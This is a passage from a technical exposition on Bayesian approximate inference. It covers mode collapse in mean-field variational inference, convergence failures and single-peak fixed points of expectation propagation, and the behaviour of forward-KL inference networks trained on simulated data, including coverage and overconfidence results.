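5. That is a mixed corner, so the reverse KL is infinite.

Any factorized $q$ with a finite reverse KL therefore puts all its mass in one component's corner, and the best factorized fit to $p$ is also the best fit to one of the components.

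Real components usually have tails, so $\varepsilon$ is small but not zero. Theorem 2.3 covers this case. Let $b$ be $\log 2$ plus the reverse KL of the best factorized fit, and let $t=b/\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If $t\le 1/2$, every optimal $q$ gives at least one of the two corners a probability of at most

$$\left(\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2t}}{2}\right)^2,$$

in the form that the revised proof supports. For small $t$ this is about $t^2/4$.

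The proof quantifies the five steps above. If $q$ puts mass at least $c$ on each of the two corners, then by independence it puts at least $2\sqrt c\,(1-\sqrt c)$ on the mixed corners, which have mass at most $\varepsilon$ under $p$. The reverse KL is then at least $2\sqrt c\,(1-\sqrt c)\log(1/\varepsilon)-\log 2$. The optimum's reverse KL is $b-\log 2$, so $2\sqrt c\,(1-\sqrt c)$ is at most $t$. Solving for $c$ gives the bound.

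Sheng and colleagues illustrate the collapse with two equal, unit-variance peaks at $(-m,-m)$ and $(m,m)$. For these, $\varepsilon=1-\Phi(m)^2$, where $\Phi(m)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $m$. Copying one peak costs at most $\log 2$, so $b$ is at most $\log 4$. The theorem then gives:

| $m$ | $\varepsilon$ | Upper limit on the smaller corner's weight under $q$ |
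|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | no guarantee |
| 2 | 0.045 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.0000006 | 0.26% |

In the fits for $m$ = 1, 2 and 3, the collapse was prominent at $m=3$, and which peak survived could depend on the initialization. When the peaks have equal weights, the two collapsed fits are equally good under the objective. Unequal weights make one fit better, but the worse fit can remain a local minimum, as in Minka's four-cell example.

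The theorem gives a sufficient condition for collapse, but collapse can begin at smaller separations. Another of their targets had equal peaks at (−2.5, −1.5) and (2, 1), which are only 2.5 apart in the second coordinate. For this target, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.12, too large for the theorem to apply, but the mean-field fit still collapsed.

### A better optimizer does not help

Theorem 2.3 describes the optimum. Sheng and colleagues call the result "algorithm-free" because any method that accurately minimizes the reverse KL over factorized distributions must produce a collapsed fit. More restarts, smaller steps or a longer run can only bring $q$ closer to that fit. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) shows a separate failure for Gaussian mixtures, where training can drop a peak that the variational family could represent. Better optimization can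 help with this second failure.

An experiment by Sheng and colleagues on two Bayesian mixture models supports the distinction. One model described the eruption times of the Old Faithful geyser. Each posterior had two equal peaks that differed only in their cluster labels. For each of five runs, the researchers fitted the mean-field approximation from several starting points, including ones built from both peaks, and kept the fit with the highest ELBO. Every selected fit gave one peak a weight of 0.000. When they also let the optimizer rotate the coordinates, a method they call rotational variational inference, all five runs kept both peaks.

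The theorem extends to $K$ components if every pair is $\varepsilon$-separated in some two coordinates, which may differ from pair to pair. Let $\tau=b/\log\frac{1}{(K-1)\varepsilon}$. If $\tau\le 2/(K+2)$, the regions of all but one component together have a weight under $q$ of at most

$$\frac{1-\tau-\sqrt{(1-\tau)^2-(K-1)\tau^2}}{2}.$$

For $K=2$ this is the earlier bound. Suppose the posterior has ten equally weighted peaks along a diagonal, and the variables are independent within each peak. If $\varepsilon$ is below about $1.7\times10^{-9}$, nine of the ten peaks together get at most 8.3% of $q$, although they hold 90% of the posterior. For unit-variance Gaussians, an $\varepsilon$ this small requires neighbouring peaks to be about twelve standard deviations apart in each coordinate, so the guarantee is much harder to obtain with many components than with two.

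The pairwise condition also excludes some arrangements that a factorized $q$ can represent. For example, a $q$ with two peaks in each variable matches four equal peaks at the corners of a square whose sides are parallel to the axes.

### Which component survives

So far each peak has been about as easy to fit as the other. In general, let $a_0$ be the reverse KL of the best factorized fit to $p_0$ alone, and $a_1$ the same for $p_1$. If the components are well-separated, the total costs are

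$$a_0-\log w\quad\text{for keeping }p_0,\qquad a_1-\log(1-w)\quad\text{for keeping }p_1.$$

This is the same trade-off between fit and weight that *CoDMD* describes for mixtures. The costs are equal when $\log\frac{w}{1-w}=a_0-a_1$, which gives the switching weight

$$w^*=\frac{1}{1+\exp(a_1-a_0)}.$$

The optimum keeps $p_0$ above $w^*$ and $p_1$ below it. (An early version of the paper gave $w^*$ as $a_0/(a_0+a_1)$, which does not follow from these costs.) If the variables are independent within each component, both fitting costs are zero and $w^*=1/2$, so the optimum keeps the heavier component.

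Suppose $a_0=1.5$ and $a_1=0.2$. For Gaussian components with two variables each, these are the reverse KL values that result from ignoring a correlation of 0.975 in $p_0$ and 0.57 in $p_1$. Then $w^*$ is about 0.79. If $p_0$ has 75% of the posterior weight, keeping it gives a reverse KL of $1.5+0.29=1.79$ nats, while keeping $p_1$ gives $0.2+1.39=1.59$. The best $q$ therefore drops $p_0$, despite its larger weight, because the family fits it less well.

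The approximation is also unstable near the switching weight. Suppose a new observation is 1.25 times as probable under $p_0$ as under $p_1$ and barely changes the shape of either component. The exact weight of $p_0$ rises from 75% to 79%, just past $w^*$, but its weight under the optimal $q$ jumps from 0 to 100%.

The bias can become much larger in higher dimensions, because the misfit to a component adds up across independent groups of variables while the component's weight enters only once. Suppose $p_0$ has ten independent pairs of variables, each with a correlation of 0.9. Each pair adds 0.83 nats, so $a_0=8.3$. If the other component is well separated and has no correlations, $w^*$ is 0.99975. The optimal $q$ would then drop $p_0$ even if $p_0$ had 99.9% of the posterior weight. It would do so because the variables in $p_0$ are correlated in the chosen coordinates, whether or not $p_0$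 is complicated in any scientific sense.

The same bias affects estimates of continuous parameters. Turner and Sahani, with Pietro Berkes, studied it in an earlier version of their work on time series. Their model had two hidden series, again with each value $\lambda$ times the previous one plus noise, and the data were noisy sums of the two. They estimated $\lambda$ by maximizing the ELBO. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens the correlations that $q$ omits, so the reverse KL grows with $\lambda$ and the ELBO peaks at a smaller $\lambda$ than the likelihood does. Even with more than 10,000 simulated observations, every approximation they tried underestimated $\lambda$, often substantially.

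A richer family did not always reduce the bias. A $q$ that kept the correlations between the two series gave too low an estimate of the observation noise variance, and one that kept the correlations over time gave too high an estimate. The mean-field $q$ ignored both kinds of correlation and had the largest reverse KL of the three, but in some settings its estimate was the most accurate because its two errors partly cancelled. For comparing hypotheses, a reverse KL that is similar for all of them can be better than one that is smaller but varies between them.

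## Expectation propagation on a two-peaked posterior

The best Gaussian under forward KL has the mean and variance of $p$, but these can't be computed directly when the posterior is intractable. *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Minka, 2001) introduced expectation propagation (EP), which replaces that calculation with many small ones. Each uses forward KL, which favors covering both peaks of a two-peaked posterior. EP sometimes does cover both, but it can also settle on one peak or fail to converge.

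### The algorithm

If the observations are independent given $\theta$, the posterior is a product of factors:

$$p(\theta\mid x)\propto t_0(\theta)\,t_1(\theta)\cdots t_n(\theta),$$

where $t_0$ is the prior and $t_i$ is the likelihood of observation $i$. In Minka's main example, each observation comes either from a Gaussian centred on the unknown or from background clutter, so the number of terms in the exact posterior doubles with every observation.

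EP gives each factor $t_i$ a Gaussian-shaped stand-in $f_i$, called a site, and $q$ is the normalized product of the sites. A Gaussian prior needs no approximation. The other sites start out constant, and EP updates them one at a time:

1. Divide site $i$ out of $q$. The result, $q_{-i}\propto q/f_i$, is the cavity distribution, which summarizes the prior and all the other observations.
2. Multiply the cavity distribution by the exact factor. This gives the tilted distribution, $h_i\propto q_{-i}\,t_i$.
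3. Compute the mean and variance of $h_i$, and make the new $q$ the Gaussian with that mean and variance.
4. Set $f_i$ to the new $q$ divided by the cavity distribution.
5. Go on to the next site, and keep sweeping through the data until the sites stop changing.

In one dimension, each division subtracts one precision from another, where precision is the reciprocal of variance. The cavity precision is the precision of $q$ minus that of the site, and the new site precision is the precision of $h_i$ minus that of the cavity. A site's precision can be negative because a site does not have to be a probability distribution. It is negative whenever the exact factor makes the tilted distribution wider than the cavity distribution.

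The first sweep of EP is the same as assumed-density filtering, an older method that goes through the data once and gives results that depend on the order of the data. In later sweeps, EP revises its early approximations using later observations. Minka reports that four or five sweeps are typically enough.

Step 3 minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(h_i\,\|\,q)$ exactly, but $h_i$ contains only one exact factor, and the rest are approximations. When EP converges, $q$ has the same mean and variance as every tilted distribution, whereas the forward-KL fit has the mean and variance of $p$. *Expectation propagation as a way of life* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2018) points out that minimizing the local divergences does not guarantee a minimum of the global one. If a single site holds the whole likelihood, the tilted distribution is $p$ itself and EP gives the exact forward-KL fit, but step 3 then requires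 the intractable moments of $p$. Putting several observations in each site is a compromise that reduces the approximation errors but makes the updates harder.

### A posterior with peaks near −2 and 2

Barthelmé and Chopin (2011), in *Expectation-Propagation for Likelihood-Free Inference*, tested EP on a model in which each observation is Gaussian with mean $|\theta|$ and variance 1. They simulated 50 observations with $\theta=2$ and used a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The data contain no information about the sign of $\theta$, so the posterior has two equal peaks near −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The Gaussian that minimizes the forward KL divergence has mean 0 and a variance of about 4.

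After one sweep, EP almost exactly reproduced that Gaussian. With two or more sweeps, the program very probably stopped before finishing, because many updates produced sites with negative precision. The researchers then moved each site only a tenth of the way to its new value at each update. This let them complete three sweeps, but the mean of $q$ drifted slowly to the right without stabilizing, and further sweeps failed as before.

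Sampling noise is unlikely to be the cause, even though their version of EP estimates the tilted moments by simulation. They used very large samples, and they note that Minka had described the same behaviour without simulation in his doctoral thesis, *A family of algorithms for approximate Bayesian inference* (2001).

A calculation with exact moments shows how the failure can arise. Suppose the cavity distribution is $\mathcal N(0,4)$, close to the forward-KL fit. The next update depends on the value of the observation:

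| Observation | Variance of tilted distribution | Precision of new site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 3.48 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 6.58 | −0.10 |

Suppose the sweep includes the observation at 1 and ends with $q$ back at a variance of 4 (a precision of 0.25). On the second sweep, EP subtracts that observation's site precision of 0.35, leaving a cavity precision of −0.10. A "Gaussian" with negative precision grows without limit away from its centre, so it is not a probability distribution and cannot be sampled. This can easily happen when $q$ spans both peaks, because its total precision is low and a single site's precision can exceed it.

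The table also shows how far one observation can move $q$. If the last observation in the sweep were 1 instead of 3, the final variance would be 1.67 instead of 6.58, so the close match after one sweep must have depended partly on the order of the data.

### Fixed points at individual peaks

EP behaves very differently on this posterior if it starts near one peak. Let $q$ be $\mathcal N(2,0.02)$, which matches the right-hand peak, and let each site be the Gaussian that equals its exact factor for positive $\theta$. Removing one of the 50 observations hardly changes $q$, and the density of the resulting cavity distribution is lower at −2 than at 2 by a factor of about $e^{392}$. The exact factor has the same value at −2 and 2, so multiplying by it leaves this ratio unchanged. The tilted distribution is practically the same as $q$, so the update hardly changes $q$.

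This $q$ is therefore almost exactly a fixed point, and there is another at the left-hand peak. Every local KL divergence is close to zero at both, but the forward KL from $p$ to $q$ is about 199 nats, compared with 2.0 for the Gaussian that spans both peaks.

Dehaene and Barthelmé (2016), in *Expectation Propagation in the large-data limit*, prove a general version of this. Any sufficiently sharp and isolated peak has at least one EP fixed point near it, which fits that peak and ignores the rest of $p$. Their proof relies on EP's similarity to Newton's method, a local search for a maximum. With many observations, each cavity distribution is narrow, so an exact factor affects the update only through the slope and curvature of its logarithm near the cavity mean. One round of updates is then nearly a Newton step, which fits a parabola to $\log p$ at the current mean and moves to the parabola's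 maximum.

Dehaene and Barthelmé also prove that EP is exact in the limit of infinite data, under conditions that include the posterior concentrating around the true value. Exactness here means only that at least one fixed point converges to the posterior. Other fixed points can remain at peaks whose share of the posterior goes to zero, so EP can put all of $q$ on one of them even with unlimited data. The proof also does not guarantee that the updates converge, even when they start close to a good solution.

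EP can have fixed points of both kinds on the same posterior. Dehaene and Barthelmé ran EP on 20 observations from an equal mixture of two Gaussians with unknown means. Swapping the two means leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the posterior has two peaks. They found three fixed points, and the starting point determined which one EP reached. Two each fitted a single peak and matched that peak's moments. The third lay between the peaks and had the correct overall mean but a slightly underestimated covariance.

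Stephenson and Broderick also saw both behaviours with a two-component mixture. They drew 100 observations, with one true mean at 2 and the other at 5, 3.5 or 2.25. EP fitted a single peak when the means were far apart and placed $q$ between the peaks when they were close. They attribute the one-peak fit to the heavy tails of $q$, which had Student-t marginals, but stress that EP does not necessarily minimize forward KL. Heavy tails cannot be the whole explanation, since Dehaene and Barthelmé found one-peak fits with a Gaussian $q$. Local fixed points would account for both experiments.

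### Conflicting outliers and negative cavity precision

*Robust Gaussian Process Regression with a Student-t Likelihood* (Jylänki, Vanhatalo and Vehtari, 2011) shows how a practical regression problem can produce a posterior with two peaks. The task is to estimate an unknown curve from noisy measurements, with a prior that makes nearby points on the curve similar. Student-t noise has heavy tails, so the model can treat a measurement far from the curve as an outlier and mostly ignore it. If two neighbouring measurements contradict each other and no others are nearby, the curve could pass close to either one.

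Suppose EP has already processed the rest of the data and now updates the sites of these two measurements:

1. The first update moves $q$ tightly around the peak near the first measurement and gives its site a large positive precision.
2. The second measurement is plausible enough to pull $q$ back towards it. The variance has to increase, so the second site gets a large negative precision.
3. On the next sweep, EP tries to remove the first site. The remaining precision is negative, and the update is impossible.

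Updating both sites at once does not avoid the problem. It first makes $q$ too narrow and places it between the peaks, and negative cavity precisions can appear a few sweeps later.

When every exact factor is log-concave, as it is for Gaussian noise, site precisions that start out nonnegative stay nonnegative under one-at-a-time updates. The Student-t likelihood is not log-concave, so this guarantee does not apply to it. Even with log-concave factors, some versions of EP can fail to converge. Dehaene and Barthelmé combined a Gaussian prior with five smooth, bell-shaped factors to give a posterior with one peak. From a poor starting point, a simplified EP that updates all the sites together alternated forever between two approximations, both completely wrong.

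### Damping, power updates and double loops

Damping moves each site only a fraction $\delta$ of the way to its proposed value. This does not change the fixed points, so a damped run that converges still gives a legitimate EP solution, but more slowly. In the harder of two examples that Jylänki and colleagues constructed, convergence also depended on the order of the updates, and EP converged for every order only when $\delta$ was below 0.3.

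Power EP, also called fractional EP, changes the approximation itself. It removes only a fraction $\eta$ of a site and multiplies by the same fraction of the exact factor:

$$q_{-i}\propto q/f_i^{\,\eta},\qquad h_i\propto q_{-i}\,t_i^{\,\eta}.$$

Power EP removes only a fraction $\eta$ of the site, so the cavity distribution keeps the rest of the site's precision. After matching moments, it scales the change in the site by $1/\eta$ so that the site still represents the whole factor. In the calculation with a total precision of 0.25 and a site precision of 0.35, removing half of the site would leave a cavity precision of 0.08, instead of the −0.10 left by removing all of it.

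Each step of power EP minimizes an α-divergence with $\alpha=\eta$, so lowering $\eta$ from the standard EP value of 1 moves the local objective towards reverse KL. A lower $\eta$ makes convergence easier, but because of this shift the approximation tends to underestimate variance and represent less of the uncertainty between peaks. In the harder regression example, a long MCMC run showed two peaks in the predictions between the contradictory measurements. Standard EP gave a very wide Gaussian with too much probability in the tails, and power EP with $\eta=0.5$ gave a much narrower one.

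Double-loop algorithms keep the standard EP conditions but find a solution more reliably. The fixed points of EP are stationary points of the Bethe free energy, which is hard to minimize because part of it is concave. Heskes and Zoeter (2002), in *Expectation propagation for approximate inference in dynamic Bayesian networks*, replace the concave part with a linear upper bound. An inner loop solves the resulting convex problem, and an outer loop then resets the bound at the new solution. No round can increase the free energy, so the method reaches a local minimum. They also prove that every stable fixed point of damped EP is a local minimum, but a local minimum need not be a stable fixed point, so a double loop can find solutions on which damped EP would never settle.

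Jylänki and colleagues compared the methods on the harder example, with the model's settings held fixed:

| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| One site at a time, $\delta=0.8$ | Kept oscillating |
| One site at a time, $\delta=0.5$ | Converged very slowly |
| All sites together, $\delta=0.5$ | Did not converge, larger oscillations |
| All sites together, $\eta=0.5$, no damping | Converged |
| Double loop | No oscillation, but over 100 iterations to get as far as one-at-a-time EP got in a couple |
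| Five sweeps of all sites, then double loop | Much faster, with a slight drift after 20 iterations |

None of these methods guarantees a good global fit. A double loop can converge to a single peak because its guarantee applies to the free energy, not the forward KL. If there are several fixed points, Minka suggests choosing the one with the lowest free energy, but this requires finding them first.

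Minka also argues that when EP fails to converge, the usual cause is a poor match between the variational family and the posterior. He recommends reconsidering the family before trying to force convergence. In one of his clutter runs, the posterior had three peaks and standard EP did not converge. A restricted version converged but captured only one peak. Barthelmé and Chopin therefore treat a failed run as an informal sign of a difficult posterior. If the ambiguity comes from one or two known parameters, they suggest running EP separately for fixed values of those parameters and combining the results. A successful run is much weaker evidence that the posterior is easy, since EP can converge without difficulty at a single peak.

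### Second moments in mixture models

Hjort and Titterington (2010), in *On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor in some simple mixture problems*, asked whether EP gives the correct variance as the number of observations grows. They wrote this version of the paper in October 2010, but it did not appear online until February 2026. They analysed a single sweep through the data and say they did not attempt complete rigour.

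One of their models is a mixture of two known densities, $f_1$ and $f_2$, with an unknown weight $\beta$ on the first. For a large number of observations $n$, standard variational inference gives $\beta$ a variance of $\beta(1-\beta)/n$. That would be correct if someone had revealed which density produced each observation. The correct variance is larger:

$$\frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{n}\left[1-\int\frac{f_1f_2}{\beta f_1+(1-\beta)f_2}\,dx\right]^{-1}.$$

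For an equal mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians whose means are 2 apart, the variational approximation gives 55% of the correct variance, however many observations there are. Moment matching gives the correct value. Hjort and Titterington obtain the same result for Gaussian mixtures with one unknown mean parameter.

The result does not extend to the weights of mixtures with more than two components. For four weights, the usual approximating family is the Dirichlet distribution, which has four parameters but would have to match three independent means and six independent second moments. In reported simulations with four known densities, the fitted distribution was somewhat too narrow but better than a cruder alternative.

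The "correct" variance in these results is the width of a single peak. One of their examples is an equal mixture of $\mathcal N(-\mu,1)$ and $\mathcal N(\mu,1)$ with $\mu$ unknown, where the data again cannot determine the sign of $\mu$. If the prior is centred at zero, the exact posterior has equal peaks near $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and its total variance stays at about $\mu^2$ as data accumulate. Their argument assumes that the mean of $q$ converges to the true $\mu$, but under their update rule a mean that starts at exactly zero stays there. If the mean does converge to $\mu$, $q$ has the right width for that peak but misses the one near $-\mu$, which holds half of the posterior mass.

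## Inference networks trained with forward KL on simulated data

Expectation propagation relies on local approximations because exact samples from the posterior for the observed data are unavailable. Simulated data come with exact posterior samples. If $\theta$ is drawn from the prior and used to simulate a dataset $x$, then given $x$, $\theta$ is an exact draw from $p(\theta\mid x)$. Training an inference network on many such pairs minimizes the forward KL averaged over simulated datasets, and researchers can then apply the network to the real data.

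### Training on simulated pairs

Each training step draws $\theta$ from the prior, simulates $x$ from $p(x\mid\theta)$, and adjusts the network's weights to raise $\log q(\theta\mid x)$, where $q(\theta\mid x)$ is the network's output for $x$. To see what this minimizes, write out the forward KL averaged over simulated datasets:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\theta\mid x)\,\|\,q(\theta\mid x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid x)}\big[\log p(\theta\mid x)-\log q(\theta\mid x)\big].$$

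On the right, $x$ comes first and $\theta$ then comes from its posterior. Drawing $\theta$ from the prior and then $x$ from the simulator gives the same joint distribution, so the expression equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\mathbb{E}_{p(x\mid\theta)}\big[-\log q(\theta\mid x)\big]+C,$$

where $C$ is the average of $\log p(\theta\mid x)$, which no choice of $q$ can change. The likelihood does not appear in the loss, so the method works even for simulators whose likelihood nobody can calculate.

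The coin from the first section is fair with probability 0.9 and otherwise lands heads 80% of the time. In 1,000 simulations of ten tosses, about 70 give eight heads, about 40 with the fair coin and 30 with the biased one. The value of $q(\text{biased}\mid\text{eight heads})$ that maximizes the total log probability is 30/70, or 0.43, which is the exact posterior probability.

Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, note that the change of order works only if the training datasets come from the model. Reverse KL averages over $q$, so it allows training on datasets from any source.

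### From wake-sleep to prior-fitted networks

The idea goes back to *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks* (Hinton, Dayan and colleagues, 1995). The paper's network has generative connections, which produce data from hidden variables, and recognition connections, which infer the hidden variables from data. In the wake phase, real data pass through the recognition connections, and training adapts the generative connections to reconstruct each layer from the layer above. In the sleep phase, the generative connections produce simulated data whose hidden values are known, and training adapts the recognition connections to recover those values.

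The original justification for wake-sleep was that both phases raise the ELBO. Bornschein and Bengio (2014) explain in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep* that this would require the sleep phase to minimize reverse KL, but it minimizes forward KL instead.

*Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation* (Papamakarios and Murray, 2016) applied the same loss to scientific simulators, an approach now called neural posterior estimation (NPE). The older method, approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), keeps the parameters whose simulated data fall within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the observed data. It is exact only as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, when almost no simulations qualify. In some cases, their network learned the whole posterior from fewer simulations than ABC needed for a single sample. Their version is sequential and uses preliminary inferences about the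 observed data to choose later simulations, while the amortized version always simulates from the prior.

Current versions of NPE usually build $q$ with a normalizing flow, a network that passes a simple distribution through a series of invertible transformations. A flow can represent several peaks and strong correlations.

Prior-fitted networks use the same loss for predictions instead of parameters. Each training example is a simulated dataset with one outcome hidden, and the network learns to give that outcome a high probability. By the same derivation, training minimizes the average forward KL to the posterior predictive distribution, the exact posterior's forecast for the hidden outcome. For the coin with eight heads, the forecast is a 63% chance of heads on the next toss. A network that left out the biased-coin hypothesis would output 50%, but readers can't tell from a single forecast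 which hypotheses contributed to it.

### Reweighted wake-sleep on real data

In wake-sleep, the generative model is still learning, so its early simulations can look quite unlike the real data. Bornschein and Bengio therefore added a wake-phase update for the inference network, which uses the real observations. For a real $x$, it works as follows:

1. Draw $K$ samples $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ from $q(\theta\mid x)$.
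2. Give each the weight $w_k=p(\theta_k,x)/q(\theta_k\mid x)$.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, which removes the unknown $p(x)$.
4. Adjust the network to raise the weighted average of $\log q(\theta_k\mid x)$.

This is self-normalized importance sampling, which gives the exact gradient of the forward KL for that $x$ in the limit of unlimited samples. A finite sample biases the estimate towards hypotheses to which $q$ already gives high probability, because any hypothesis missing from the sample gets no weight.

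Suppose two hypotheses, A and B, each have half of the posterior, but $q$ gives B very little. The average weight that step 3 assigns to B is:

| Samples $K$ | $q(\mathrm{B})=0.01$ | $q(\mathrm{B})$ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 0.1% |

The correct answer is 50% throughout. If $q$ has almost dropped B, the estimate is roughly $K$ times $q(\mathrm{B})$, so $K$ must be comparable to $1/q(\mathrm{B})$ for the bias to be small. The average also doesn't show how rarely B is sampled. In the last cell, 999 out of 1,000 updates contain no sample of B and use weights from A alone.

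With $K=1$, the normalized weight is always 1, so the update does not depend on the posterior. Each update raises $q$ at a point sampled from $q$. These updates average to zero for any given $q$, so they do not systematically move it towards $p$, and the random steps tend to leave it concentrated on one possibility.

Large models need many more samples. *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow* (Le, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) cites a result that relates the number required to the exponential of the forward KL. If each variable adds 0.2 nats, this exponential is about 22,000 for 50 variables and 485 million for 100. *Massively Parallel Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (Heap, Leech and Aitchison, 2023) reduces the problem by drawing $K$ samples of each of $n$ variables and weighting all $K^n$ combinations. The computation stays manageable if the model has enough conditional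 independence.

Le and colleagues compared the sleep and wake updates and found that neither was always better. In a model of sentence structure, samples from $q$ rarely produced a parse that matched the given sentence, so the wake update was badly biased and the sleep update did better. When the generative model was a mixture of 20 clusters that started far from the truth, the wake update with many samples did best.

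The mixture experiment also shows how forward KL can drop hypotheses when the generative model is learned at the same time. With $K=2$, the sleep version's generative model ended up using only the first ten clusters. The inference network matched the posterior of that reduced model well, so the sleep phase did not push it to change. The generative model learned from samples that never included the other ten clusters. The wake version lost five clusters.

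Drawing 20% of the samples from a uniform distribution instead of $q$, a technique called defensive importance sampling, fixed the problem for the wake version. With only 20 clusters, uniform draws reach each one fairly often, but in a large continuous space they may almost never land where the posterior has weight.

### Sampling without relying on $q$

McNamara, Loper and Regier (2024), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference*, tested the wake update on a posterior shaped like two thin, separate crescents. The update collapsed $q$ to a point-like region within 1,000 steps, even though $q$ was a flexible flow. Drawing half the samples from the prior helped, but the fit was still poor. They conjecture that the collapse comes from a "circular pathology", in which $q$ supplies the samples used to train it.

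SMC-Wake instead takes its samples from sequential Monte Carlo. The sampler starts with draws from the prior and introduces the likelihood gradually. At each stage it reweights the draws, duplicates those with high weights and moves them with short MCMC steps. Because the sampler does not use $q$, a hypothesis missing from $q$ can still appear among the training samples. On the crescents, SMC-Wake was the only one of the three methods to recover the shape of the posterior.

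In a model with 50 unknowns, 100 independent runs of 100 samples each gave a much better fit than one run of 10,000 samples, with a similar amount of computation. The large run put most of the weight on a few samples, and the network overfitted to them.

*Markovian Score Climbing* (Naesseth, Lindsten and Blei, 2020) uses a Markov chain instead. The algorithm keeps a current sample of $\theta$, moves it with an MCMC step that leaves the posterior unchanged, and then adjusts $q$ to raise its log density at the new position. *Markov Chain Score Ascent* (2022) describes a variant that makes several moves per adjustment and averages the gradients. The bias vanishes as the chain runs longer, and Naesseth and colleagues show that their method converges to a local optimum of the forward KL.

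However, the chain's proposals come from $q$, so a poor $q$ makes it move slowly, and training can stop long before the gradient is close to unbiased. In another test with 50 unknowns, McNamara and colleagues ran Markovian score climbing for 500,000 gradient steps and reached an average forward KL of 2,339 nats. A chain with proposals from sequential Monte Carlo reached 1,387 nats in 40,000 steps, though each of its MCMC steps took more computation. Both results are very poor, since the Gaussian family they used could match the posterior almost exactly.

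### Convergence to the global optimum

Training on simulated pairs avoids the sampling problem, and *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (McNamara, Loper and Regier, 2025) proves that under certain conditions it also avoids local optima.

If $q$ belongs to an exponential family, such as the Gaussians, forward KL is strictly convex in the natural parameters $\eta$ of the first section. The average over datasets is then strictly convex in the function that maps $x$ to $\eta$, so at most one function minimizes it. The loss is not convex in the network's weights. But as a network becomes wider, its output behaves more like a linear function of its weights during training, and gradient descent on the weights approximates descent on the convex problem.

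The proof assumes a network with one hidden layer whose width goes to infinity, continuous-time gradient descent, and a bounded data space. It also assumes that the limiting kernel, which describes how a weight change for one input affects the outputs for others, is positive definite and that the function space associated with this kernel contains an optimal function. The theorem does not cover the most common form of NPE, which uses normalizing flows, because flows are generally not exponential families.

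The experiments used ordinary finite networks. One task was to infer five cluster centres. The prior fixed their order, but the wrong orders explained the data equally well and created local optima for the ELBO. Maximizing the ELBO found the correct order in only 2 or 3 runs out of 100. Minimizing forward KL found it in all 100, because the simulated pairs always listed the centres in the right order. In another experiment, on the rotation angle of handwritten digits, the forward-KL fit had a lower reverse KL than the ELBO fit, even though maximizing the ELBO is meant to minimize reverse KL.

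In both experiments, the true posterior had one dominant peak. If the posterior has two peaks and $q$ is a single Gaussian, the global optimum is still the wide moment-matched fit. The theorem also assumes exact averages over the model's simulations, while most users of NPE have a limited number of simulations.

### The coverage study by Hermans and colleagues

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested whether NPE and its competitors give trustworthy error bars by measuring expected coverage. For each simulated pair, they computed the smallest region containing 95% of $q(\theta\mid x)$ and checked whether the true $\theta$ was inside. For an exact posterior, it is inside 95% of the time. A method with lower coverage is overconfident, and one with higher coverage is conservative. They repeated this for levels from 5% to 95%.

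They argue that conservative errors are preferable in science because failing to exclude an implausible value does much less damage than wrongly excluding a plausible one, which can send research in the wrong direction.

The study covered seven methods:

- two amortized ones, NPE and neural ratio estimation, which trains a classifier to estimate the ratio of likelihood to evidence;
- sequential versions of both, and a sequential method that learns the likelihood;
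- two forms of approximate Bayesian computation.

The seven benchmarks ranged from toy problems to estimating the masses of colliding black holes and the effect of dark matter on streams of stars. For each simulation budget, from 1,024 to 131,072, Hermans and colleagues trained five networks per amortized method and tested them on at least 5,000 new simulated pairs. The other methods fit one dataset at a time, so the researchers repeated the whole procedure for 300 datasets, except on the two astronomical problems, where this took too much computation.

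Every method was overconfident on at least one benchmark. Overconfidence was usually worst with few simulations and with the non-amortized methods, which are designed for that setting. Running many simulations did not guarantee good coverage. Hermans and colleagues suggest that if an early round of a sequential method wrongly excludes some parameters, later rounds never simulate from them, so the error persists or grows.

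### Why forward KL did not prevent overconfidence

Forward KL tends to produce mass-covering approximations only when the variational family cannot match the posterior. If a flow can match it, only the true posterior minimizes the exact objective.

For modest errors, forward KL penalizes an approximation that is too narrow only slightly more than one that is too wide. Suppose the posterior is a Gaussian and $q$ is a Gaussian with the right mean but $s$ times the right standard deviation. The forward KL is then $\log s+1/(2s^2)-\tfrac12$. At $s=0.8$ it is 0.058 nats, and the 95% interval of $q$ covers the truth only 88% of the time. At $s=1.25$ it is 0.043 nats, and coverage is 98.6%. The extra penalty of 0.015 nats for the narrower approximation is weak protection against overconfidence.

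The finite number of simulations then pushes $q$ towards being too narrow. If the data are continuous, each simulated $x_i$ normally occurs once, with a single parameter $\theta_i$. For a Gaussian $q$ with mean $m(x)$ and variance $v(x)$, the loss on that pair is

$$\tfrac12\log\big(2\pi v(x_i)\big)+\frac{(\theta_i-m(x_i))^2}{2v(x_i)}.$$

A network flexible enough to set $m(x_i)=\theta_i$ for every pair can lower the loss without limit by shrinking $v(x_i)$. The network would learn the correct posterior only because it has to give similar answers for similar datasets. With few simulations, it can partly memorize the pairs instead. Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, describe NPE's overconfidence as this kind of overfitting. When they trained NPE on a predator-prey model, the loss was much lower on the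 training pairs than on new ones.

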